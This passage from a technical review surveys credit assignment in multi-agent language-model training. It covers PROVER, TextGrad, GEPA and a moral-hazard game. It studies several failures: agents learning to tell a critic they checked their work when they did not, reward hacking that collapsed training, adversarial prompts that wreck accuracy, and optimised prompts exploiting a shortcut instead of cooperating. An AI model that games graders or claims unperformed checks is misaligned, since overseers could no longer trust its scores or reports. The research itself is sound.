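A language model can also decide only where to look, and leave the measurement to replay. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do this in PROVER, which trains single language-model agents on long tasks. It applies to groups in which some attempts succeeded but fewer than half did:

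1. A judge reads one successful run, searches the failed ones for recurring difficulties, and picks a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference.
2. The program restores the state just before the segment and the state just after it, and the current policy continues eight times from each.
3. The difference between the two success rates is the segment's estimated worth. If it is positive, the program adds it to the GRPO advantage of every token that the agent wrote in the segment.

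Jung and colleagues compared PROVER with CriticSearch, in which a language model labels individual actions and the labels directly become credit. Both methods used gpt-5.4-mini as the judge or critic. The scores are average success or accuracy, in percent, over household tasks, online shopping and question answering with search.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
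| GRPO with as many extra rollouts as PROVER | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

PROVER beat CriticSearch in five of the six combinations of model and task, and the extra rollouts alone did not help GRPO. The repeated measurements are three evaluations of each model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

PROVER generated only 2 to 17 percent more text per update than GRPO, because it replays from just two points in one run. A judge might similarly reduce the amount of text generated for long agent chains by choosing which message to replay. But if the judge overlooked the decisive message, that message would receive only ordinary GRPO credit.

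### How a critic can mislead training

A language model's assignment of blame can be plausible and still wrong. *JudgePanel* (2026) notes that general-purpose language models have systematic biases as evaluators. Even an ideal judge would sometimes fail, because the transcript may lack the necessary information. Zhang proves that it is sometimes impossible to tell from the transcript even whether an action helped or harmed.

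Suppose an agent uses search tool A in half its runs and tool B in the other half, depending on a server fault that the transcript doesn't record, and every run succeeds. If A always works and B would have failed in the runs where the agent used A, choosing A over B raises the average success rate by 50 percentage points. If instead B always works and A would have failed in the runs where the agent used B, choosing A lowers it by 50 points. The transcripts are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires an experiment that restores the hidden state and switches the tool.

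A second danger is that agents learn to raise the critic's score without doing better work. This is probably worse for language-model agents than for the game-playing networks in most of these experiments, because language-model agents can make claims about their own work. For example, a planner can add "I have carefully checked every step" to every plan. If the critic scores plans higher when they include that sentence, a method like LLM-MCA will train the planner to write it, whether or not it checks anything. The same problem arises with judges of debates.

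To guard against flattery, SEPO limits how much the ratings count, and PROVER lets rollouts set the amount of credit. Ben-Gal and Tong's rule for baselines suggests a stricter safeguard, hiding the agent's output and everything that followed from it from the critic. Flattery then has no effect, but the critic can no longer judge whether the message was good.

A third worry arises when the critic and policy belong to the same model family. If both share a false assumption, the critic will rate messages that rely on it highly, and training will make such messages more common. If the critic is also being trained, its ratings can shift to match the policy's mistakes. SEPO has this risk because the agents being trained also do the grading, although the external verifier limits how far they can drift on questions where some attempts fail.

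Jung and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B to judge runs by Qwen3.5-4B. The trained agent did about as well on household tasks as one trained with gpt-5.4-mini as the judge (98.5 against 98.3 percent), but worse on shopping (44.2 against 47.9) and search (45.8 against 47.0). This is mildly reassuring, but the judge was fixed and did not set the size of the credit, so the experiment doesn't test whether a critic and a policy would drift together.

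### Correct credit and useful credit

Most of the evidence for these methods is that teams perform better with them. A critic can improve performance by explaining the goal or rewarding small steps, even if it often confuses one agent's contribution with another's. Zhang therefore treats a judge's verdict as a proxy until someone compares it with the results of an intervention, such as replaying the run with a different action.

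The experiments with PROVER come closest to such a comparison. On the search task, replay gave a positive estimate for 58.5 to 72.4 percent of the segments chosen by the four language-model judges, compared with 19.5 percent of segments chosen at random. The random segments were also longer, so covering more of each run does not explain the judges' higher rate. This is good evidence that a language model can find steps that matter.

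The evidence about any one segment is weaker, because eight continuations is a small sample. If the agent succeeds half the time both before and after a segment, the segment is worthless, but luck will still make its estimate positive about 40 percent of the time. Because PROVER ignores negative estimates, such a segment would receive an average bonus of about 0.10. The bonus is therefore a biased measure of worth, even though the estimate it is based on is unbiased. But luck affects both the judges' choices and the random ones, and is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them.

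A higher rate of positive estimates did not always lead to better training either. The judge gpt-5.4-nano had the highest rate, 72.4 percent, and the agent trained with it scored 43.5 percent on search. The agent trained with gpt-5.4-mini scored 47.0 percent, although that judge's rate was 62.5 percent. Jung and colleagues suggest that gpt-5.4-nano, the smaller model, chose longer segments, which are more likely to contain something useful but show less precisely where it is.

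PROVER also tests only whether a judge can find helpful steps in successful runs of a single agent, which is a different task from identifying the team member responsible for a failure. C3 could test the second task directly by replaying the failed run from the message that the critic blames.

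## Improving a team by rewriting its prompts

LangMARL rewrites agents' prompts. Most work on this approach concerns compound AI systems, which are programs made of several model calls and tools, joined mostly by text, such as a team of agents. Every model call has a prompt as well as weights, so a developer can freeze the weights and search for the prompts that give the highest average score. After a bad result, the optimiser (the program that changes the prompts) still has to solve the credit assignment problem of working out which agent's prompt to change.

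### Passing criticism backwards

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, treat a compound system as a graph of texts and pass written feedback through it from the end to the beginning. Their simplest example makes two model calls:

$$\text{Prediction} = \mathrm{LLM}(\text{Prompt} + \text{Question})$$

$$\text{Evaluation} = \mathrm{LLM}(\text{Instruction} + \text{Prediction})$$

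The plus sign joins two texts. The first call answers the question and the second judges the answer. Only the prompt may change. If the question is the shirt problem and the prompt is "Solve the problem", one update might go as follows:

1. The model subtracts the 10 percent tax from the 25 percent discount, takes 15 percent off and answers 34 dollars. The second call judges this wrong, because the tax applies to the discounted price.
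2. A third call reads the prediction and the evaluation, and explains how to improve the prediction: take off 25 percent first, then add 10 percent of what remains.
3. A fourth call reads the prompt, the prediction and the criticism of the prediction, and explains how to improve the prompt: it should ask for percentage changes one at a time.
4. A fifth call reads the prompt and the criticism of it, and writes a new prompt: "Solve the problem. Apply percentage changes one at a time, in the order given."

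In a larger system, a text used in several later steps receives feedback from each of them. This feedback takes at most one extra model call per connection in the graph. In one of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' examples, the rewritten prompt included an instruction to list every item with its quantity before adding them up, and accuracy rose from 77.8 to 91.9 percent.

### Where the comparison with gradients fails

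Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the word "gradient" a metaphor. Both methods start from the final result and move back through the steps that produced it, so the metaphor fits the order of the work, but it fits the mathematics much less well.

| | Numerical gradient | Written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Passing feedback to an earlier step | The program multiplies by an exact derivative | A model gives its opinion of how the earlier text affected the later one |
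| Feedback from several examples | Numbers add up, so opposite signals cancel | Comments sit side by side, and a model has to reconcile them |
| Size of the change | The gradient has a length, and the developer sets a step size | Feedback has no magnitude, and the model may rewrite one word or everything |
| Effect of an update | A small enough step along the exact gradient improves the score | A rewrite may make the score worse |

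The first row is the most important. If a loss $L$ depends on $y$, and $y$ depends on $x$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

and the program can calculate both factors. *TextGrad* uses the same notation, but a model call stands in for the multiplication. If that call misjudges how the prompt influenced the answer, nothing in the procedure corrects it. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, note that the case for methods of this kind is mainly empirical and lacks theoretical grounding.

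*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that written feedback does not behave like a gradient in practice. The experiments optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operators. Gradient-based training on wrong answers teaches a model those answers, but putting wrong answers into the written feedback did not significantly lower test accuracy on any of the three tasks. Even ten passes over the same wrongly labelled questions did not teach the model the wrong labels. Rewriting the prompt in one call, directly from the graded answers, also worked about as well as the chain of criticisms, except on the logic puzzles in one setting.

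The likely explanation is that the rewrites mostly add general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short, which helps whatever the labels are. The experiments could reliably detect only large effects, so the labels may matter a little. But if wrong labels do so little harm, the feedback can't carry much information about particular mistakes.

Developers usually guard against bad rewrites by testing each one on validation questions and keeping it only if the score improves. Checking the work with extra model calls is less dependable. *TextualVerifier* (Situmorang, Krisnadhi and Wibisono, 2025) used TextGrad to revise answers to exam questions and had a model check TextGrad's work by majority vote. Checking the criticisms of the answers raised accuracy from 68.2 to 70.4 percent, but checking the revised answers lowered it to 65.0 percent.

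### Feedback that considers the other inputs

If $y = a \times b$, the derivative of $y$ with respect to $a$ is $b$. To know how a change in one input would affect the result, one has to know the other input. Wang, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *How to Correctly Do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems*, point out that TextGrad leaves this out. Suppose a step with output $w$ reads several inputs, and $g_w$ is the criticism of that output. The two methods compute the feedback $g_v$ for one input $v$ from different information:

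$$\text{TextGrad:}\quad g_v = h(v,\, w,\, g_w)$$

$$\text{Semantic backpropagation:}\quad g_v = h(\text{all inputs to } w,\, w,\, g_w)$$

Here $h$ is a function that usually involves a model call. In the shirt example, the solver's input contains its own instructions and the planner's plan. If the instructions include "follow the plan exactly" and the answer is wrong, a critic given only the instructions and the answer can't determine whether the instructions or the plan caused the mistake, but it can if it is also given the plan.

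Wang and colleagues tested the correction on a team that judges whether political statements are lies. Five agents each analyse one attribute, such as the statement itself or the speaker's party, and a sixth combines their analyses. The full method reached 71.2 percent accuracy. Without the other inputs it reached 63.2 percent, which is lower than the 66.0 percent reached by a version that received no feedback on its outputs. These are averages of five runs with standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the correction probably helps, but by how much is uncertain.

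The same experiment gives much stronger evidence for validating rewrites. When Wang and colleagues accepted every rewrite without validation, accuracy on a yes-or-no task fell to 49.2 percent. But Melcer and colleagues found no significant benefit from validation in most of their settings, so its value seems to depend on how often rewrites do harm.

### Long chains of agents

Written feedback also degrades as it passes through successive steps. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens, named after well-known problems in training deep neural networks. In an exploding textual gradient, every step keeps the comments it receives and adds its own, so the message grows until the useful part is hard to find or the text no longer fits in the model's context. Summarising the message at every step keeps it short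 but causes a vanishing textual gradient, in which the feedback loses its detail. For example, "Replace ≥ with > in the loop condition" can become "improve the algorithm" after a few steps, which doesn't tell the agent that wrote the loop what to change.

They measured both problems in a four-step code-writing system, which they extended to 20 steps by adding stages that tidied the code or its documentation.

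| Measure | 4 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length of TextGrad's feedback | 2,000 tokens | Over 32,000 tokens |
| Useful updates, TextGrad with summaries | 36 percent | 5 percent |
| Useful updates, Textual Equilibrium Propagation | 37 percent | 33 percent |

The length roughly doubled each time the system gained four steps. An update is useful if it improved the output of the step it applied to. The added steps did no essential work, so there was less to improve, which could explain part of the drop in useful updates. It can't explain all of it, because the alternative method kept finding improvements in the same system.

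Textual Equilibrium Propagation (TEP) gives every agent its own critic, so criticism doesn't have to pass along a long chain from the last agent to the first. This keeps the feedback about the same length however many agents there are. In what Chen, Deng and colleagues call the free phase, the critic scores the agent's output for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and the agent's settings change until the scores stop changing. In the nudged phase, the optimiser makes small edits to each prompt, guided by the goal of the whole task, and keeps an edit only if the system's validation score doesn't fall.

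On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, TEP scored 48.7, compared with 33.9 for an unoptimised system and 24.9 for TextGrad. Local feedback helped only when combined with a test of the team's result. Without the nudged phase, TEP's score fell to 22.3, so four agents that each satisfied their own critic made a worse team than unoptimised agents. Something similar happened in Jha and colleagues' number task when each agent earned a reward only for its own list.

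### Searching for better prompts

Other optimisers generate many prompts and choose among them by score. DSPy, a software library for building compound systems, includes several of these. The developer builds a program from modules, each of which is a model call with a stated job, and an optimiser tunes the modules' prompts.

DSPy's optimisers assign credit to modules in different ways. BootstrapFewShot runs the program and copies examples from high-scoring runs into the prompts. If it selected runs by the final score alone, the bad plan that the solver compensated for in the shirt example could become a model for future plans. COPRO changes the instructions of one module at a time, so a change in score points to that module.

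MIPROv2 varies the prompts of all the modules together. It collects sets of examples, has a model propose instructions, and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose between combinations (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025, *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*). This means that it fits a statistical model that predicts the program's score from the choices made for every module, and tries the combinations that look promising. A module gets credit if combinations with its new prompt tend to score well. Assigning credit precisely in this way takes many trials. With 6 instructions and 12 sets of examples for each module, a program with two modules has 5,184 possible combinations, of which Ziems and colleagues' setting tries 12.

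GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) combines search with written feedback. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a pool that contains only the original program and repeat these steps until the budget runs out:

1. Choose a program from the pool, and choose one of its modules by taking the modules in turn.
2. Run the program on a small batch of tasks and record what every module read and wrote, along with any text the evaluation produced, such as a compiler's error message.
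3. Show this record to a language model, which works out what the module did well or badly and rewrites its prompt.
4. Run the changed program on the same tasks. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on a larger validation set.

GEPA keeps any program that is best on at least one validation task, unless another program makes it redundant. When choosing a program to build on, it favours those that lead on many tasks. A program with a mediocre average may contain the only prompt that solves a certain kind of question. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this selection rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, against 6.1 for always building on the program with the best average.

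The model that reads the record in step 3 assigns credit by judgement, like the critics in the previous section. Step 4 is closer to replay because it changes one module's prompt, keeps the rest of the program the same, and checks whether the team's score improves. C3 compares single messages in this way, while GEPA compares prompts that affect every message a module writes. Because the batch is small, a rewrite can score better by luck, but a mistaken diagnosis usually wastes only a few runs because GEPA keeps a rewrite only if the score improves.

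### Results against reinforcement learning

Two groups have compared prompt optimisation with GRPO on the same programs. Their average scores, in percent, were:

| Study and model | Untuned | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | MIPROv2, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues, six tasks, Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | not tested |
| Ziems and colleagues, three tasks, Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 73.1 | 71.1 | not tested | 73.9 |
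| Ziems and colleagues, three tasks, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7 | 69.3 | 68.9 | not tested | 72.8 |

In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA used an average of 3,936 and spent most of those on validation. GRPO trained adapters, but training all the weights gave a similar result. GEPA scored higher on five tasks, and GRPO scored higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, with 38.0 percent to GEPA's 32.0 percent.

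Nearly all of GEPA's net lead comes from two tasks in which the program has to search for facts. GRPO barely raised the scores on these tasks. On one of them, HoVer, the score rose only from 35.3 to 38.7 percent. Ziems and colleagues used a different program and measure for HoVer, and there GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 60.6 to 71.0, a slightly larger gain than MIPROv2's. They later reached 75.3 by grouping whole runs, changing the loss function and tuning the group and batch sizes. A weak result for reinforcement learning can therefore come from how it was set up, and Agrawal and colleagues' figures don't establish that rewriting prompts works better than training weights in general.

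The difference in compute is clearer. In Ziems and colleagues' experiments, MIPROv2 took 1.4 hours on one H100 and gained an average of 3.7 points across the two models. GRPO, which gave every module the program's final reward, took 18.7 hours on two H100s and gained an average of 4.9 points.

It is also unclear how much the more elaborate prompt optimisers contribute. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) compared GEPA with a simple method in which a model looks at a few random examples and writes new prompts, which are kept if they score best on validation questions. The simple method doesn't read a record of the run or try to identify which module caused a failure. On six tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, both methods raised the average score from 50.2 to 61.1 percent, but the simple one used an average of 1,761 rollouts, compared with 3,936 for GEPA.

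The two methods tied overall, but their results differed by task. GEPA scored 65.0 on HotpotQA against 59.0 for the simple method, and also did better on one of the two mathematics tests. The simple method did better on following instructions, protecting private information and checking claims. GEPA's lead on HotpotQA may come from finding which step went wrong, but the comparison doesn't separate this from the other parts of its search. These were single runs with different budgets, so small gaps mean little. Still, the simple method got most of the benefit on several tasks without assigning credit between modules, which suggests that many of the original prompts were poor.

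Prompt optimisers also need enough calls and a starting prompt that can still be improved. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that GEPA returned the original prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs with a limit of 250 calls, and in 5 percent of runs with 1,000 calls. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), GEPA found no improvement on a mathematics test where the original prompt already scored near the maximum.

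### Prompts and weights compared

A developer can easily undo a prompt change by restoring the old text. Prompt changes also work on closed models and can transfer between models. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues optimised on Qwen3-8B raised the average of GPT-4.1 mini, which could not have used an update to Qwen's weights, by 9.0 points. Prompts that GEPA optimised on GPT-4.1 mini itself raised it by 12.2 points.

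People can also read a prompt and sometimes discover that a higher score has a bad cause. One of Melcer and colleagues' best prompts for logic puzzles included the false claim that every puzzle has a definite answer. In some of the puzzles, it is impossible to tell whether a character is lying. Forbidding the answer "unknown" still raised accuracy, because the model had been giving it too often. Melcer and colleagues traced the instruction to a critic that had misjudged one puzzle. If the model had learned the same habit through weight training, there would have been no written instruction to trace. GEPA likewise found a shortcut in the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, which the next section describes.

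Reading a prompt doesn't always reveal what it will do, though. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. One resulting prompt combined an ordinary instruction about answer format with remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model copied the words "final answer" from the instruction instead of giving a number.

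An optimised prompt may also suit only the tasks used to choose it. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, GEPA's prompts for protecting private information contained many exceptions taken from particular training examples, and they scored 90.1 percent, while much shorter prompts scored 94.1. The paper's simple method had a worse problem on an instruction-following benchmark, where it scored 96.7 percent on validation questions and 51.5 percent on test questions. Some of this gap arises because the method picks the candidate with the highest validation score, which luck can raise. The reported budget is consistent with 20 candidates and 30 validation questions. Luck would then add roughly 17 points, so the validation questions were probably also easier or of a different kind. Weight training can overfit too, but prompt search takes little compute, so it is tempting to reuse a small validation set many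 times.

Weight training can change behaviour that nobody thought to address in a prompt. In a fact-checking program that Ziems and colleagues trained, one module took notes for another that wrote search queries. Before training, the notes sometimes listed part of the claim as an established fact. After training with only the program's final reward, the notes in some examples marked that part as unconfirmed by the search results, which gave the other module something specific to look for. Ziems and colleagues picked these examples by hand from cases where training had helped, so the examples don't show how common the change was. A prompt could have included an instruction to mark unconfirmed parts, but only if the optimiser had detected the problem.

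Ziems and colleagues combined the two methods by optimising the prompts first, so that GRPO would start from better runs. This gave the highest average for both models, though the gain over GRPO alone was 3.5 points for Llama and only 0.8 for Qwen. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) reports that on difficult HoVer questions, prompt optimisation followed by reinforcement learning reached 18.7 percent, no better than reinforcement learning alone, and a larger budget for the prompts didn't help. Running GEPA repeatedly during the weight training instead reached 22.9 percent.

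This is probably because a prompt is tuned to a particular set of weights. When *Learning, Fast and Slow* paired the trained weights with a prompt optimised for the original model, accuracy fell from 21.2 to 17.9 percent. Later training can also make a model ignore its prompt, as happened with an instruction to be honest in the debate experiments described below. A developer who relies on prompts to control a team therefore has to retest them whenever the weights change.

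## Agents that stop contributing, and teams that take shortcuts

Whether a developer trains weights or rewrites prompts, the result depends on what each agent gains by working for the team. Economists study this incentive problem in firms as moral hazard, which arises when work takes effort that other people can't observe. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyses teams whose members see only the team's total output and are paid from it.

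Suppose each member of a team can work or stay idle. Working adds 1 to the team's output, which the members split equally, and subtracts 0.3 from the worker's own reward. The team as a whole therefore gains 0.7 whenever a member works. In a team of two, a member who works gets back 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 it gives up. In a team of four, it gets back only 0.25, so each member does better by staying idle, whatever the others do.

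No other split would keep all four working. If one member slacks, output falls by 1 and nobody knows who was responsible, so to deter everyone the rule has to cut each member's pay by at least 0.3. Those cuts total 1.2, but the team has lost only 1. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) uses this argument to prove the general theorem that when members can vary their effort continuously, no rule that pays out exactly what the team produces can sustain the efficient amount of work, even in a team of two.

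A rule that sometimes withholds money can remove the incentive to slack. If each of the four members receives 0.9 when output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise, a member who slacks while the others work saves 0.3 but loses 0.9. Somebody outside the team has to administer such a rule, which Holmstrom saw as a reason for firms to separate ownership from labour. Even under this rule, all four may stay idle, because one member's work can't bring output to 4 if the other three are idle.

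### Why a shared score is different

Unlike money, a training reward can be given in full to every agent. If four agents each receive the full team score, an agent whose effort adds 1 to that score receives the whole 1, so the effort is worthwhile even if it incurs a penalty of 0.3. Effort usually doesn't lower a language model's reward anyway, unless the reward penalizes length or some action. Zhang's survey treats free-riding under shared reward as the direct counterpart of the lazy-agent problem in older multi-agent reinforcement learning, but Holmstrom's theory doesn't explain why free-riding would happen under a shared reward.

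The incentive to slack returns if the program divides the credit among agents, or if it penalizes one agent alone for work that mostly benefits another. Otherwise, laziness must have a different cause. The agent's output may have stopped affecting the result, so that training no longer improves the agent, or the training objective may be faulty.

### The lazy agent in ReMA

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that one agent became lazy in ReMA, where a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on a mathematics problem. The two agents share weights but have different prompts, and every turn receives the GRPO advantage of the whole run. After training, the reasoning agent often copied or summarised the planner's text, or wrote nothing.

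In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner did the whole calculation but overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent left its first reply blank and then repeated 2,520 as the final answer.

To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and compared its predictions for the next message with and without the block. If the predictions hardly changed, the message had little causal influence. They compared three conditions, using a 7-billion-parameter model for both agents:

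| Condition | Reasoning agent's influence | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Substantial | 75.0 percent |
| Trained with ReMA | Far below the planner's | 74.4 percent |
| Trained with ReMA, with prompts against trivial replies | Closer to the planner's, but below the untrained level | 75.6 percent |

The accuracies differ by only three to six problems out of 500, so the influence measurements are better evidence. In a longer training run, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. But influence doesn't measure usefulness, because a misleading message can have a large influence and a correct check that confirms the plan may have very little.

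Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of the objective. ReMA divides each run's contribution to the update by its number of turns, to stop long runs from dominating. Let $g_S$ and $g_L$ be the gradients from the same turn in a short run and a long run, with $T_S$ and $T_L$ turns. Then

$$\frac{\|g_S\|}{\|g_L\|} = \frac{T_L}{T_S}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the long run's gradient relative to the short run's before the division. Suppose a run with a blank reply takes two turns, a run with a real exchange takes four, and both succeed. If $\kappa = 1$, training reinforces the blank reply twice as strongly. Runs with lazy replies did have fewer turns during the first 20 training steps.

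This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues write that the division also favours short runs when both runs fail, but their formula implies the opposite, because the larger gradient then reduces the short run's probability more strongly. If blank replies and real exchanges succeed equally often on a problem, the effects on successful and failed runs cancel on average. The division can therefore speed up a drift towards short runs when they already score better, but it can't create a preference for them when long runs succeed just as often. It may matter more that the planner and the reasoning agent are the same model. The planner can solve many problems by itself, and once it does, the reasoning agent's text makes little difference to the reward.

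### Making the second agent matter again

The remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

1. It removes the division by the number of turns.
2. It adds a bonus for causal influence, based on how much hiding a message changes the probability of the next one. The program averages this over similar messages from different runs, so that the bonus depends less on one particular wording.
3. It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and start again. A restart earns +1 if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and −1 if it does the reverse.

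The program weights the normalised influence and restart signals by 0.1 each and adds them to the usual advantage. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Single agent with GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

ReMA, whose second agent went idle, did worse than a single agent at every model size. Dr. MAMR reversed this result, and the reasoning agent's influence rose during training. Its 7-billion-parameter team scored 52.3 percent on OlympiadBench. The score fell to 47.9 percent when Zhang and colleagues restored the division, to 45.3 percent without the influence bonus, and to 50.6 percent without restarts.

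The comparison with the single agent is not quite even, because Zhang and colleagues first taught the team's model to restart by fine-tuning it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart. The influence bonus also rewards an agent for changing what comes next, whether or not the change is an improvement. A large bonus could therefore produce agents that interfere needlessly, much as a bonus for parallel work can produce useless sub-agents.

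Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring each of ReMA's turns with a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps. Training collapsed within about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. But the formula they give adds the score to PPO's probability ratio rather than to the advantage, which could destabilise training by itself.

### A game in which helping is costly

ReMA's reasoning agent paid nothing for its effort. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game in which effort does have a private cost, as in Holmstrom's theory. In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, each agent must choose one of several options with visible values. One option is secretly unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. With two agents, a round has four stages:

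1. Observation: each agent sees its own options. Agent 1 might have A worth 13, C worth 8, B worth 6 and D worth 2, and agent 2 might have C worth 11, A worth 10, D worth 7 and B worth 5.
2. Work: each agent either answers an easy question of its own, for a reward of 0.35, or pays 0.10 to query the other agent's case. Here, a query by agent 2 reveals that A is unsafe for agent 1, and a query by agent 1 reveals that C is unsafe for agent 2.
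3. Note: an agent that queried can post an anonymous warning on a public board.
4. Final choice: each agent picks an option. The correct choice is the most valuable safe one, which is C for agent 1 and A for agent 2. A correct choice earns 0.15, and if all the agents choose correctly, each earns another 0.50.

The payoffs below are for one agent, assuming that agents pass on and use every warning correctly and that an agent without a warning picks the unsafe option.

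| | Partner queries | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Two agents do better if both query than if neither does, but an agent that queries alone does worst of all. An agent gains by querying only if the chance that its partner also queries is above 90 percent. A larger deduction from an agent's payoff for each query makes cooperation harder still. When the deduction is between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents would do better if both queried than if neither did, but each would gain by leaving the querying to the other.

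Malenfant tested 14 open-weight models and four frontier models on the game without training any of them for it. At the standard cost of 0.10, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time and teams of Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 77.8 percent of the time. Muse Spark 1.1 reached 22.2 percent, Nemotron-3 Ultra, a large open model from NVIDIA, reached 20.0 percent, and Fable 5 never succeeded. Sol queried 98.9 percent of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70.0 percent at 0.30 and 4.4 percent at 0.40. It kept cooperating through most of the range of costs at which an agent would gain by leaving the work to its partner.

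Larger teams failed for different reasons. In teams of ten, Sol still queried 96 percent of the time, but the team succeeded in only 68.9 percent of rounds because all ten agents had to choose correctly. Opus queried 90 percent of the time in pairs but 14.7 percent in teams of ten, and none of its teams of ten succeeded.

### Models that help at a private loss

In the full game, a model may decline to query because it distrusts its partner. Malenfant removed this uncertainty by scripting the partner, so that the team succeeded if the tested model queried and failed if it didn't. The model received a share $\alpha$ of the two agents' combined team reward of 1. Querying at cost $k$ then earned it $\alpha - k$, and answering its own question earned 0.35, apart from a reward of 0.15 that it received either way. Querying therefore pays when $\alpha$ exceeds

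$$\alpha^*(k) = 0.35 + k$$

For example, at a cost of 0.10, the boundary is a share of 0.45. Below that share, a query still benefits the team but leaves the agent that makes it worse off. Each member of Holmstrom's team of four is in this position.

Malenfant recorded 3,015 decisions per model, at nine different costs. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model queried.

| Model | Share 0.05 below the boundary | At the boundary | Share 0.05 above | All cases with a private loss |
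|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 68.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 46.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 70.2 |
| Fable 5 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 |

For three models, Malenfant estimated the share at which the query rate crosses 50 percent. The estimates were on average within 0.013 of the predicted boundary for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. These small errors come mostly from how the models act in an exact tie, when Sol usually queries and Nemotron almost never does. Muse and Fable queried more than half the time at every setting, so they have no crossing point.

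The models that helped at a loss understood the payoffs. When asked separately which action earned more, all five were right at least 99.7 percent of the time. In one explanation, Fable acknowledged that it would earn 0.05 more by not querying, then refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Opus gave similar reasons when it queried at a loss, and gave them more often when the loss was large than just below the boundary. These explanations don't establish what caused the choices, but they fit the behaviour better than an arithmetic mistake does.

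This willingness depended on the setting. In the full game, where the partner was another model, Fable queried 55.6 percent of the time when queries were free and 5.6 percent at a cost of 0.15. So a model may help when a script guarantees success but not when the outcome depends on others.

A model can follow its assigned reward precisely and still be a worse teammate. Sol and Nemotron did what the payoff rewarded. If a developer divides credit so that checking another agent's work lowers the checker's own reward, a model that maximises its reward will stop checking.

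### Success without cooperation

Malenfant then used GEPA to rewrite the models' prompts for a higher score in the full game. With Muse, team success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while querying fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The agents always avoided the unsafe option even though they had almost stopped querying to find out which one it was.

They could do this because the unsafe option had the highest value in every round of the standard game. The agents' instructions didn't mention this regularity, but it showed up in the scores of many rounds. All three of Muse's optimised prompts contained the same rule, to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and take the next one. In the example above, the rule correctly picks C for agent 1 and A for agent 2. It also leaves each agent free to answer its own question, so the team can average 1.00 per agent in the score that GEPA received, against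 0.55 for the intended route.

Malenfant kept the prompts fixed and changed the regularity. When the unsafe option no longer depended on value, Muse's success fell to 12.5 percent. When the least valuable option was always unsafe, it fell to zero, even though the most valuable option was then always safe and an agent needed no warning. The altered versions were not too hard, since Muse scored 89.1 and 100 percent in them with its original prompt.

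Cooperation and the shortcut could not be told apart from the score alone. Three optimised prompts for Opus all reached 100 percent in the standard game. With one, the agents queried every time and still succeeded in every round after the change. With the other two, the agents used the shortcut and their success rate collapsed after the change, as it had with Muse's prompts. GEPA doesn't always find the shortcut. Its prompts for OLMo3.1-32B, an open model, raised success from 27.3 to 91.1 percent, with agents querying 98.4 percent of the time.

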